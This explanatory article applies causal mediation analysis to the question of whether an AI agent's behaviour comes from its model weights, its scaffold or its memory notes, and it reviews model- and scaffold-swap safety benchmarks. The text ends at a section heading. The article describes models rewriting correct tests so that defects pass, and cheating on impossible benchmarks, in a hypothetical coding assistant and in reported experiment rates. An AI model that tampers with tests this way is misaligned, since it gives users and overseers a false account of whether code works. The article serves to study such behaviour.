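# Attributing an AI agent's behaviour to its weights, its scaffold or its accumulated memory

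## What are an agent's weights, scaffold and accumulated state, and why are their effects hard to separate?

An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a task, then carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results until the task is complete. Agents write code, answer customers and manage files, and many keep notes from one session to the next. When an agent misbehaves, the people responsible for it want to know whether the fault lies in the trained model, the surrounding software or the material the agent has built up while working, because the repair depends on the source. Fixing the model may require retraining, for example, while deleting a line may be enough to fix the notes.

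Suppose a coding assistant has worked on one company's project for six weeks. In the first week, a test (a small program that checks whether other code gives the right output) fails, and the assistant finds and fixes the bug. In the sixth week, a test fails because the permission check lets strangers in, and the assistant makes the test pass by rewriting it to expect that result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues the ways coding agents game their rewards, calls this test-oracle tampering, meaning changes to the tests, fixtures or expected outputs that decide whether code is correct.

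The company's engineers open the assistant's notes and find an entry from week two with the instruction to update the test when a test disagrees with the code. That was sound in week two, because someone had changed the code on purpose and the test was out of date. The note now looks like the cause of the assistant's behaviour, but the model wrote it because the software around the model had instructed it to record how it solves problems.

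The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real experiment. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave models ten sessions of legitimate repair work in which the code was correct and read-only and the test was out of date. Each model kept its own notes, often along the lines of "solution.py is frozen; when a test disagrees, update the test." The models were then given 50 broken safeguards, such as access checks and expiry checks, whose tests were correct. The code was still read-only, so the right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. In 3% of episodes without memory and 82% with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, altered the test so that it no longer caught the defect. With raw transcripts of the repair sessions instead of notes, the rate was under 1%, so for that model the harm came from its own summary of the work. For Sonnet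 4.6, an earlier model, the transcripts were harmful too, raising the rate from 11% without memory to 45%.

### The three components

The *weights* are the trained parameters of the language model. They stay fixed while the agent works, unless someone retrains or replaces the model.

The *scaffold* is everything the developer builds around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every task), any persona, the tools, the control loop, and the rules for storing and retrieving memory. Many papers call it the "harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that some authors reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the model runs and "harness" for the software that then executes it. In practice, the software keeps reassembling the prompt and tools during a run, so this distinction rarely holds.

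The *accumulated state* is everything the agent carries forward from earlier work. It includes the memory store (notes kept deliberately for later), the conversation history, and the files the agent has written.

Much of the engineering literature divides an agent into two parts, the model and the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of both together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, represents an agent as a pair of model and harness and includes the store of state in the harness. This division suits developers, who supply the storage, but is less useful to someone investigating an agent's behaviour. Two customers who install the same assistant may find six weeks later that one copy edits tests and the other does not. Both copies still have the same weights and scaffold, but their accumulated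 state differs. *SIA* (2026) separates this state from the scaffold by defining the scaffold as the part of the agent that is "fixed code rather than model output", which excludes notes that the model writes.

### One working cycle

When a task arrives, the scaffold assembles the text that the model will read: the system prompt, descriptions of the tools, the task, and whatever it retrieves from the accumulated state. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the scaffold starts each session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes that the model has written for itself, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Other scaffolds search a larger store for entries that resemble the task, or let the model issue its own searches.

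The model then reads files, runs commands and makes edits, and each result goes back into its context. Last, the agent updates its accumulated state. In Claude Code, the model decides whether anything from the session would be useful to note for a future conversation. Edits to the project's files persist whether or not the model takes notes.

The *writer* is the model that produced an accumulated state, and the *actor* is the model now acting on it. They are the same model in the simplest arrangement, but they can be different. In *AUTOMEM*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a game-playing agent in which one copy of a model, fine-tuned for the purpose, manages the memory files while an unmodified copy chooses the moves.

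Two equations describe the cycle for session t:

Bₜ = f(W, S, Rₜ, Xₜ, εₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = g(Mₜ, Bₜ, Xₜ, W, S)

In the first equation, B is the agent's behaviour, W the weights, S the scaffold, and R the retrieved part of the accumulated state M. X is the task, including everything users and documents supply during the session. The last term, ε, is chance, which matters because models sample their words, so the same input can lead to different actions. The second equation gives the state that the next session inherits. It also includes the weights and the scaffold, because the scaffold often calls the model once more to summarise the session or tidy the memory store. That call involves chance too, which the equation omits for brevity.

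Published equations for an agent's output and memory differ in where they include the model. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, a benchmark of agent memory over 50 to 200 sessions, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) write the next memory as a function of the old memory and the session's dialogue, with a single parameter that combines the internal model, the prompts and any word limit. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) include the frozen weights in their equation for the output but not in their equation for the next memory. That is enough for their purpose of estimating the value of individual stored items. Attribution requires separate terms for the weights and the scaffold in both the output and memory equations.

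### The causal graph

The same structure can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The weights, scaffold, task and retrieved state all have arrows to behaviour. The stored state, scaffold and task have arrows to the retrieved state, as do the weights if the model writes the search query. Behaviour, task, weights, scaffold and stored state all have arrows to the next stored state, and the pattern then repeats.

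The weights therefore affect what the assistant does in week six in two ways. They affect it directly when the model reads the failing test and acts. They also affect it through earlier sessions, because the model wrote a note in week two that the scaffold supplied to it in week six. The scaffold also affects week six both directly and through earlier sessions.

An *intervention* sets one variable and lets everything downstream follow. Deleting the week-two note before the permission test fails is an intervention on the state. Statisticians write do(M = m) for setting a variable M to m, to distinguish it from observing that M equals m. The distinction matters here because the task affects both retrieval and behaviour, a problem that Behnam and Wang identify in logged memory data generally. Suppose the company's logs show that the assistant edits tests more often when the note is in its context.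 If the scaffold retrieves that note only for tasks with failing tests, the note appears only in sessions where the assistant has a reason to edit tests, so the correlation would appear even if the note had no effect.

A *counterfactual* concerns one run that has already happened. For the run in which the assistant rewrote the permission test, the counterfactual question is whether it would have done so without the note if everything else, including the chance draws, had been the same. Repeated interventions yield a rate, such as the 82% and 3% for Sonnet 5. Rates that far apart make it likely that the notes mattered in any given episode of tampering, but nobody can observe the same episode both with and without them.

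A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that separates the part of an effect that runs through a mediator from the rest. Accumulated state is a mediator because the weights and the scaffold both affect later behaviour partly through it. Retrieval is another mediator, between the stored state and the behaviour. In the model Behnam and Wang use, a stored item that never reaches the context cannot change the output, so deleting it has no effect, however harmful it would have been if retrieved.

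### Memory as a product of the other two

An agent's behaviour is hard to divide into percentage shares for its weights, scaffold and memory, because the model wrote much of that memory under the scaffold's rules.

The model can change the meaning of information when it writes a memory. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, users told the agent during routine coding chores to stop asking for confirmation. Five models then wrote 599 notes, 93% of which were rated as broader than the instruction. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a stored memory that turned a person's plan to build an academy into a claim that she was already building it, and her friends' general support into support for that project. Neither change had any basis in the source.

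Models also differ in what they keep when they write memory. Zhu and colleagues ran the same memory designs with different models. In one design, which repeatedly consolidates its own text, 30% of the facts were missing at the last checkpoint when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the memory and 88% when the newer Haiku 5.5 did. In two designs that index the raw conversation, no facts were lost with either model. So the weights can affect the memory a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the scaffold.

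The scaffold also shapes the memory when the weights are held fixed. In the work by Wu and colleagues, the agent playing the dungeon game NetHack filled its map file with thousands of duplicate coordinates, which made the useful entries hard to find. A revised scaffold introduced a format that removed the duplicates. In Crafter, a survival game, several rounds of such revisions raised the agent's progress from 25% to 47% without changing the model. Some of that gain may have come directly from better prompts, since the revisions changed those too.

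In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three scaffold changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a system prompt instruction to be brief, and a bug in session handling. The scaffold was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but the bug caused it to do so on every later turn. The model carried on with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw forgetfulness and odd tool choices. The fault was in the scaffold, but it did its damage through accumulated state, and from outside it looked like a worse model. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, even with full access to the weights, scaffold and state.

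Whether the assistant edits tests because of its memory or its weights therefore depends on which of the two we count the writing of the note under. Comparing models does not settle this by itself. Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so that only a cheating solution passes. Notes from legitimate repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Fable 5 may have written more careful notes, or it may have been less swayed by careless ones. The cheating rates cannot show which, because each model worked from its own notes, so changing the model changed both who wrote the notes and who acted on them.

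Memory also has causes outside the agent. Users correct the agent, documents supply facts, and the tasks it works on determine what it can learn. If Sonnet 5's ten sessions had contained no stale tests, it would have had no rule about updating tests to write down. Part of the responsibility for a harmful note may therefore lie outside the agent.

### Boundary cases

When it is unclear whether something is scaffold or accumulated state, a workable rule is to count it as scaffold if it comes with a fresh installation and as accumulated state if it was added or changed through later use.

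A persona prompt that the developer wrote is scaffold. Some agents can edit their own persona, stored in what *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) calls "soul.md"-style files, and those edits are state. Restoring the original file may not restore the agent's original behaviour. Tallam gave an agent a more decisive persona, let it build up memory, then restored the old persona and kept the memory. A judge model's score for the decisive style was 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 under the new persona with memory, and 5.4 after the reversal. The evidence is thin because the experiment covered only one model and five tasks. The simulated users had also rewarded speed and confidence during the memory phase, so the memory might have favoured a decisive style under any persona.

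Skill files, which hold reusable instructions for a recurring kind of job, can also belong partly to the scaffold and partly to the state. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) counts them as part of the harness, which is accurate for skills that a developer ships. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes skills that agents create, revise and maintain themselves, and those revisions belong to the state. With a version history, it is easy to tell the developer's text from the agent's changes.

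Instruction files that users write are harder to classify. Claude Code reads one named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and Anthropic advises users to add to it when the model makes the same mistake a second time. The initial version can count as scaffold, but the later additions are state because, although a human typed them, they were written in response to the agent's behaviour.

Files that were in the workspace before the agent are part of the task, and files the agent has written or changed are state. The rewritten permission test is therefore behaviour in the session when the agent rewrote it and state in every later session, where it seems to show that strangers should have access.

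When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the scaffold gets a summary of the history and continues from that. The rule for summarising is part of the scaffold, but the summary itself is accumulated state, even within one session. Evaluators cannot always read the summary. *Context Compaction Deep Dive* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can receive its summary as an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. An evaluator could keep or drop the whole item but could not remove one sentence from it.

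If a provider updates the model without announcing it, the weights change partway through an agent's history, and the new model works from notes the old one wrote. The weights can also change within a single task. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays reports from users that Claude Code hands work to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expect, which shows only in detailed logs. The decision to delegate is part of the scaffold, but different weights do the work. An evaluator who does not record which model answered each call will tend to attribute the resulting behaviour to memory, because it is the only component that visibly changed.

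## Which effects can be defined, and what does each one measure?

Replacing an agent's model changes both the writer of its memory and the actor that uses it, which hides their separate effects. Epidemiologists met this problem with smoking, which causes heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure and partly in other ways. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising only the exposure in a trial cannot separate the two routes without special assumptions, even if every participant spends time in both arms. They also defined the direct and indirect effects that most later work uses. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, renamed these "natural" effects and linked them to causal graphs.

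For an agent, the choice of model takes the place of smoking, and the accumulated state takes the place of blood pressure. The outcome is the rate of some unsafe action, such as rewriting a correct test, on a fixed set of test tasks. Write M(A) for the state that model A would have built up over the past weeks, and Y(B, M(A)) for the rate when model B acts on that state. The first position names the actor and the second the writer. (B is a model here, and no longer stands for behaviour.)

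Two models give four combinations. The rates in this example are invented:

| | State written by A | State written by B |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 2% | 10% |
| B acts | 6% | 30% |

In ordinary use, each model works from its own notes, so only the 2% and 30% rates occur. Measuring the other two rates requires giving each model the other's notes.

### What each effect measures

The *total effect* of replacing A by B is the difference when everything downstream follows:

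TE = Y(B, M(B)) − Y(A, M(A)) = 30 − 2 = 28 points

A buyer would want to know how much worse the assistant would be today if the company had installed B instead of A on the first day.

Most companies face a different decision. They already have an assistant with six weeks of A's notes, and they are thinking of upgrading it to B. On the morning of the upgrade, B inherits those notes. The *natural direct effect* is the change that results:

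NDE = Y(B, M(A)) − Y(A, M(A)) = 6 − 2 = 4 points

A safety test run that morning would measure these 4 points. It would miss any further rise over the next weeks as B adds its own notes, with no other change to the model or the scaffold.

Pearl illustrates the natural direct effect with discrimination law. According to a US appeals court, such cases depend on how the employer would have treated a person of another race if "everything else had been the same". The imagined employee keeps the real employee's qualifications, just as B keeps the notes that A wrote.

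Now suppose that the company ran B from the start, saw trouble, and went back to A without clearing the notes. The rate falls from 30% to 10%, which is still 8 points above what A would have reached on its own notes. Those 8 points are the *natural indirect effect*, the change when A stays the actor and only the state is replaced:

NIE = Y(A, M(B)) − Y(A, M(A)) = 10 − 2 = 8 points

The *controlled direct effect* compares the models on a state m that the evaluator chooses, such as an empty memory or a vetted set of notes:

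CDE(m) = Y(B, m) − Y(A, m)

The controlled direct effect has a separate value for each memory state m. A benchmark that starts each model with no memory measures the effect only for the empty state, and that value may be a poor guide to how the models differ once they have notes. In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because it is defined with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a normal dose is positive. Similarly, if model B were dangerous only when its memory contained a kind of note that model A never writes, an upgrade from A to B would look safe at first, while B had only A's notes.

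There is no controlled indirect effect. Fixing the state blocks the effect through memory, but no choice of state stops the current model from affecting behaviour directly. Pearl could therefore define the indirect effect only by letting the state change to what the other model would have written.

### Why the split depends on the order of replacement

The direct and indirect effects, 4 and 8 points, sum to 12, but the total effect is 28. To account for all 28 points, we have to replace the two parts one after the other.

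Replacing the actor first raises the rate from 2% to 6%, and then replacing the state raises it to 30%. In this order, the direct effect is 4 points and the indirect effect is 24. Replacing the state first raises the rate from 2% to 10%, and then making B the actor raises it to 30%. The indirect effect is now 8 points and the direct effect is 20. Both calculations are correct, and they use the same four rates.

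Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give both splits in one equation, using names that come from Robins and Greenland. An effect is "pure" when measured with the other part still at its starting value, and "total" when the other part has already changed. So the 4 and the 8 are pure effects, and the 20 and the 24 are total effects.

The word "natural" is less reliable, because authors use it for both kinds. Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the original model as actor, which gives 8 points. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the natural indirect effect with the new treatment in place, which gives 24, and notes that only this version and the natural direct effect add up to the total effect. Two evaluators could run identical experiments, both report "the natural indirect effect", and differ by a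 factor of three. It is safer to name the actor, as in "8 points with A acting" or "24 points with B acting".

The gap between the two versions is the *interaction*, the part of the change that appears only when the actor and the state change together:

Interaction = 30 − 6 − 10 + 2 = 16 points

A simple mechanism could produce all these numbers. Suppose the state affects behaviour only through whether it contains a note saying that tests may be edited. A leaves such a note in 10% of histories and B in 50%. Without the note, neither model ever rewrites a correct test. With it, A rewrites one in 20% of episodes and B in 60%. Multiplying the frequency of the note by the rate of rewriting when it is present gives the four cells: 10% of 20% is 2%, 10% of 60% is 6%, 50% of 20% is 10%, and 50% of 60% is 30%.

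The direct effect is larger on B's states because more of them contain the note. When the note is present, B's rate is 40 points higher than A's, and when it is absent the models behave alike. The note is present in one in ten of A's histories and half of B's, so the direct effect is 4 points on A's states and 20 points on B's.

Interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. An agent would show this pattern if B wrote notes in a shorthand that A ignored and A's notes gave B no reason to misbehave, so that each swap on its own would look harmless.

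In such cases the state is both a moderator and a mediator. *Mediation Analysis* (MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz, 2007), a review for psychologists, distinguishes the two roles. A moderator changes the size of an effect, as the note does when it widens the gap between the two models.

### What removing the memory would change

The mechanism with the note also separates two questions that are easy to run together: how much of the effect passes through memory, and how much of it would disappear without memory. The 28 points have four parts:

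- 0 points are the difference between the models when no note is present.
- 4 points come from B obeying notes that A would have left anyway.
- 8 points come from A's response to the extra notes that B leaves.
- 16 points come from B's stronger response to those extra notes.

All 28 points depend on memory, since deleting the note from every store would remove them. But the second part is not mediated by memory, because replacing the writer did not create the notes involved. They already existed, and B reacted to them more strongly. So at most 24 points are mediated.

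The ImpossibleBench figures from Liang and colleagues allow part of this calculation with real models. With notes, the rate is 19% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for Claude Opus 4.8, so the total effect of replacing the first model with the second is 55 points. Without notes, the rates are 18% and 29%, so the controlled direct effect with memory empty is 11 points. The remaining 44 points depend on memory in some way. Dividing them further would require the rates for each model working from the other's notes, which are missing.

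### Averaging the orders

Averaging over both orders avoids having to choose one. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives each component its average contribution over all orders of replacement. In the four-cell example, the weights get (4 + 20) / 2 = 12 points and the state gets (24 + 8) / 2 = 16, which add up to the full 28. Giving each component its pure effect plus half of the interaction produces the same result.

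The equal division of the interaction is a convention. Nothing in the agent corresponds to it, and it hides what a repair would achieve. Compare the example with a second invented pair of models, whose effects simply add:

| | With interaction | Without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A acts on A's state | 2% | 2% |
| B acts on A's state | 6% | 14% |
| A acts on B's state | 10% | 18% |
| B acts on B's state | 30% | 30% |
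| Shapley share of the weights | 12 | 12 |
| Shapley share of the state | 16 | 16 |

The Shapley shares are identical in the two pairs. But suppose the company has been running B with the notes, at a rate of 30%, and can make only one repair. In the pair with interaction, going back to A while keeping the notes lowers the rate to 10%, and replacing the notes while keeping B lowers it to 6%. In the pair without interaction, the same repairs lower it to 18% and 14%. Someone who had only the Shapley shares would expect 18% and 14% in both pairs, and would underestimate the effect of each repair by 8 percentage points in the pair with interaction.

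When the effects interact, the two repairs overlap. Changing only the actor removes 20 of the 28 available points, and changing only the notes removes 24, so a company that has made one repair will gain much less from the other.

The average becomes harder to interpret with more components. If evaluators vary the current model, the current scaffold and the state, they must fill eight cells and average over six orders. If they also want to know whether the old model or the old scaffold made the state what it is, they need sixteen cells. The definitions themselves still apply. For instance, the natural direct effect of a new scaffold is the change in behaviour on the day it is installed, while the agent still has the notes it wrote under the old one.

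### Why the proportion mediated can mislead

Researchers often summarise a mediation analysis with the *proportion mediated*, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published health studies, found that more than a third of those studies reported it.

In the four-cell example, the proportion mediated is 24/28 (86%) if B is the actor and 8/28 (29%) if A is. Memory therefore seems to be the main problem in the first case and a minor one in the second.

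Expressing each effect as a percentage of the total makes no sense when the effects have opposite signs. Suppose that A has an unsafe rate of 10% with its own notes, while B has a rate of 6% with A's notes and 12% with its own. B acts more safely than A when both use A's notes, which gives a direct effect of −4 percentage points, but B writes worse notes, which gives an indirect effect of +6 points. The total effect is +2 points, so memory accounts for 300% of it and the weights for −200%. An evaluator who reported only the total would conclude that the two models are about equally safe. Reporting both effects in points shows that it would be better to keep B and change how it takes notes.

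Some software does not compute the proportion in such cases. For example, *manymome*, a package for the statistical language R, gives one only if all the effects have the same sign.

A small total effect makes the proportion unreliable even when the signs agree, because a small error in the denominator can change the ratio greatly. With 500 test episodes for each of the rates above, the standard error of the 2-point total would be about 2 points, so a repeat of the experiment could easily produce a total near zero and a proportion in the thousands of per cent. The review cites a simulation in which the proportion was unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people, and counts 21 papers that reported it for samples of that size. It also warns that the proportion can be large when the effects are too small to matter. If notes raise an agent's rate of deleting files from 0.01% to 0.02% and nothing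 else changes, memory accounts for 100% of a negligible difference. In such cases, the review recommends reporting the indirect effect with its confidence interval and omitting the proportion.

### States drawn at random

The notes M(A) vary, because a model restarted from the same point will write different notes and different customers give it different things to write about. A natural effect is defined within each history, so to find Y(B, M(A)) for one customer, B has to act for that customer using the notes A would have written for them. If the customer has only ever used B, those notes do not exist.

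An *interventional effect* relaxes the matching. The evaluator collects many states written by A and gives the actor one at random. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, define a direct effect as the effect of changing the treatment while the mediator is still drawn at random from its baseline distribution. They call this the natural direct effect. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, object that the name was already established for a different quantity.

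The two quantities can differ considerably. Suppose that A writes the note about editing tests only for the 10% of customers who have old, badly maintained projects. With the note, B rewrites correct tests in 60% of episodes on old projects and 20% on others. Without it, B never does so. If every customer's assistant keeps its own notes, B's overall rate is 10% of 60%, or 6%. If the evaluator shuffles the notes among customers, nine out of ten copies go to the other projects, where the note has less effect, and the overall rate is 2.4%. The 6% figure predicts what would happen after an upgrade, while 2.4% would be the right figure for a company that pools its agents' notes and hands them out without regard to project.

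This difference disappears, on average, when evaluators test every copied state on the same tasks in the same environment, because only the state then carries over from the customer. This is a good reason to use fixed test tasks, although the results may not apply to the customers' own work.

Shuffling can also produce an indirect effect that no agent in use would show. If B writes the note only for customers whose assistants have no permission to edit tests, replacing the writer changes no assistant's behaviour through memory. But when the evaluator shuffles B's notes, some reach assistants that can edit tests, and the measured rate goes up. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) gives the conditions under which an interventional effect does measure mediation.

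Interventional effects remain attractive because they need weaker assumptions. The original versions did not add up to the total effect, but Vansteelandt and Daniel adapted them so that they do. They also extended the method to several mediators at once, including cases where nobody knows which mediator affects which. This suits agents because an assistant's notes influence the files it writes, and those files influence its next notes. An evaluator who wants separate figures for notes and files will therefore seldom be able to say which came first.

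### Splitting the model into a writer and an actor

Natural effects have long troubled some statisticians because they refer to a person in two conditions at once. For a smoker, Y(B, M(A)) is their outcome if they smoked but had the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker. Robins and Richardson describe the experiment that would reveal this outcome. The experimenter would stop the person from smoking, record their blood pressure, "return each subject to their pre-intervention state", then make them smoke while holding their blood pressure at the recorded level. This can't be done when the outcome is death, because subjects who die can't be returned to their earlier state.

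Pearl had defended the practical value of such quantities with examples that Robins and Richardson develop into one about cigarettes. Suppose manufacturers will soon be able to remove all the nicotine from tobacco, and health officials want to predict how many heart attacks the new cigarettes will cause. Suppose also that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins do not affect blood pressure. Smokers of the new cigarettes will then have a smoker's exposure to the other toxins and a non-smoker's blood pressure, so their heart attack rate is the quantity that had seemed impossible to observe.

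Robins and Richardson noticed that nobody in this story intervenes on blood pressure. The manufacturers change the cigarette. Smoking has two components, nicotine (N) and everything else (O), which always occur together in existing data: smokers get both and non-smokers get neither. The new product sets N to 0 and O to 1. Effects defined by assigning the components of a treatment separately are now called *separable effects*. If the story's assumptions hold, including that no unmeasured factor affects both blood pressure and heart attacks, officials can predict the result from a trial of ordinary smoking:

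Σ (heart attack rate among smokers with blood pressure z) × (share of non-smokers with blood pressure z)

where the sum runs over all levels z. Once the new cigarettes exist, a trial can prove the prediction wrong. Robins and colleagues value the approach mainly for this reason, since no experiment on smoking and blood pressure alone could test the original claim.

The same idea applies whenever two things always occur together. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) uses it to separate the effects of an operation from those of the anaesthetic.

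Agents already have an equivalent of the nicotine-free cigarette. Choosing a model ordinarily determines both which model writes the memory and which one acts on it, but a company can give these jobs to different models. To measure Y(B, M(A)) directly, it lets A work for five weeks, copies the state, and starts B on the copy. Swapping the models gives Y(A, M(B)), so experiments can cover all four combinations of memory and acting model. Evaluators can also restore the agent's software and files to their earlier condition and try again, which was impossible with the smokers. They cannot reset the customers, so the earlier weeks have to use recordings or simulated users if both models are to start from the same place.

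The split measures mediation through memory only if two conditions hold, both of which correspond to assumptions in the cigarette story. First, the writer must affect later behaviour only through the copied state. This fails if, for example, A sent emails during its five weeks and the recipients now make different requests as a result, because the copy leaves out that influence. Second, the actor must have had no influence on the state. This holds when B takes over at a definite moment and acts on a frozen copy.

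It fails when the two models share the work throughout, as in the game-playing agent of Wu and colleagues, where one copy of a model keeps the memory files and another chooses the moves. The acting model's moves affect what there is to record, so exchanging that model would change the memory too. The experiment would still be useful for learning how to combine two models, but it would not isolate the effect that passes through memory. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) warns more generally that if the treatment also changes something else that affects both the mediator and the outcome, separable effects no longer reflect mediation through the mediator alone.

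That paper also describes a case where separable effects work better. When the outcome is survival and researchers measure the mediator repeatedly, natural effects are not well defined, because a person who would have died under one treatment has no later mediator value under that treatment. Agents that run for months can raise the same difficulty. If B does something so serious in week three that the company shuts it down, B never produces a week-six state, and Y(A, M(B)) is undefined for week six. Evaluators can still ask how long an agent would last if one model were assigned to write and another to act from the beginning, as long as they accept that the acting model will influence what the writer records. The paper concludes that no approach is best in general.

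### Mediation analysis inside networks

Many AI researchers know causal mediation analysis from a different use, in which the mediator is activity inside the model. Vig and colleagues introduced it to the study of language models in 2020, and Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to look for the places where a model recalls facts. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech in Multimodal Language Models?* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three runs this takes. In the first, the model completes a prompt such as "The capital of Italy is", and the researchers save its internal activations. In the second, they add noise to the words that name the subject, which makes the right answer less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation, and the rise in the probability of the right answer is the indirect effect of that component. This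 is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the noisy prompt as the starting condition. The technique, also called activation patching, is now a standard tool of interpretability research. Modica and colleagues applied it to 754 prompts in SpiritLM, a model that takes both text and speech, and found strong effects around the subject when the prompt was text and much weaker, more diffuse ones when it was spoken. In such studies the weights stay the same, the cause is a change in the prompt, and the mediator exists only while the model processes that prompt. They can help to explain why a model obeys a note that is already in its context, but not how the note came to be written weeks earlier. One model's activations also cannot generally be used by a model with a different architecture, whereas any model that reads English can use notes written in plain English.

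## How much does behaviour change when the model or the scaffold is swapped?

Many researchers have swapped an agent's model or scaffold, mostly to measure how much each contributes to benchmark scores. Their estimates of the scaffold's share range from 0.5% to 38%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they compared and how they calculated the share.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, several models each run in several scaffolds on the same tasks, and every model-scaffold pair runs more than once. If a company tests model A only in its own scaffold and model B only in a rival's, a difference between the scores could come from either the models or the scaffolds.

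With a complete set of pairs, each score can be split into parts. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of medical agents, use this equation, with slightly different letters:

yᵢⱼᵣ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼᵣ

Here y is the average score of model i in scaffold j on run r, and μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α is the model's average over all scaffolds and runs, minus μ. The scaffold effect β is the scaffold's average over all models and runs, minus μ. The interaction γ is what remains of the model-scaffold pair's average after subtracting μ, α and β, so it is positive when a model does better in a scaffold than expected from their separate averages. The residual ε is a single run's score minus its pair's average.

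To compare the sizes of these effects, we square each term and add it up over all the scores. If every pair has the same number of runs, the four sums add up to the total squared deviation from μ:

SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(scaffold) + SS(interaction) + SS(runs)

Dividing each sum by the total gives that component's share of the variance.

### Safety benchmarks in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A set of sycophancy questions tests whether a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth benchmark mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, to test whether the model refuses only the harmful ones.

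Each model answered every question in four configurations:

- **Direct:** the model receives the question with no scaffold.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the results.

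After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The exclusions included 2,000 sycophancy answers that were recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when prompted directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to count differences within 2 points as equivalent, and ReAct and the critic met that standard. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The drop was still 5.6 points after excluding Claude Opus 4.6, which had helped build the evaluation software.

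Yet the scaffold accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, compared with 1.5% for the model and 15.1% for the benchmark. A further 77.6% is variation among answers from the same model, scaffold and benchmark. The 0.5% is consistent with the 7.3 points from the same data because each answer is either safe or unsafe, so single answers vary a great deal from question to question. When 74% of answers are safe, the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance of the four configuration averages is about 0.0009, roughly half a per cent of that. A scaffold can therefore reduce safety enough to matter to a company while explaining almost none of the variance in single answers.

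The averages also combine opposing effects. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points but raised the refusal score by 8.4. The critic looks harmless on average, but it reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. A follow-up experiment kept the number of calls fixed and replaced minimal instructions to check for bias with aggressive ones. This lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 1 and 23 points. The models answered "unknown" more often when the passage gave the answer.

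On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average by just 0.4 points, but individual models moved much further:

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

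Applying the equation to only Opus and Llama, in the direct and map-reduce configurations, shows how this can happen. The four rates average 30.5%. Each model's average differs from that by 10.1 points, and each configuration's average by 0.5 points. The interaction adds or subtracts 8.9 points in each cell. When these differences are squared, the model accounts for 56% of the variance, the interaction for 44% and the scaffold for 0.1%, even though changing the scaffold moved both models' rates by more than 16 points, in opposite directions.

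### How map-reduce changed the question

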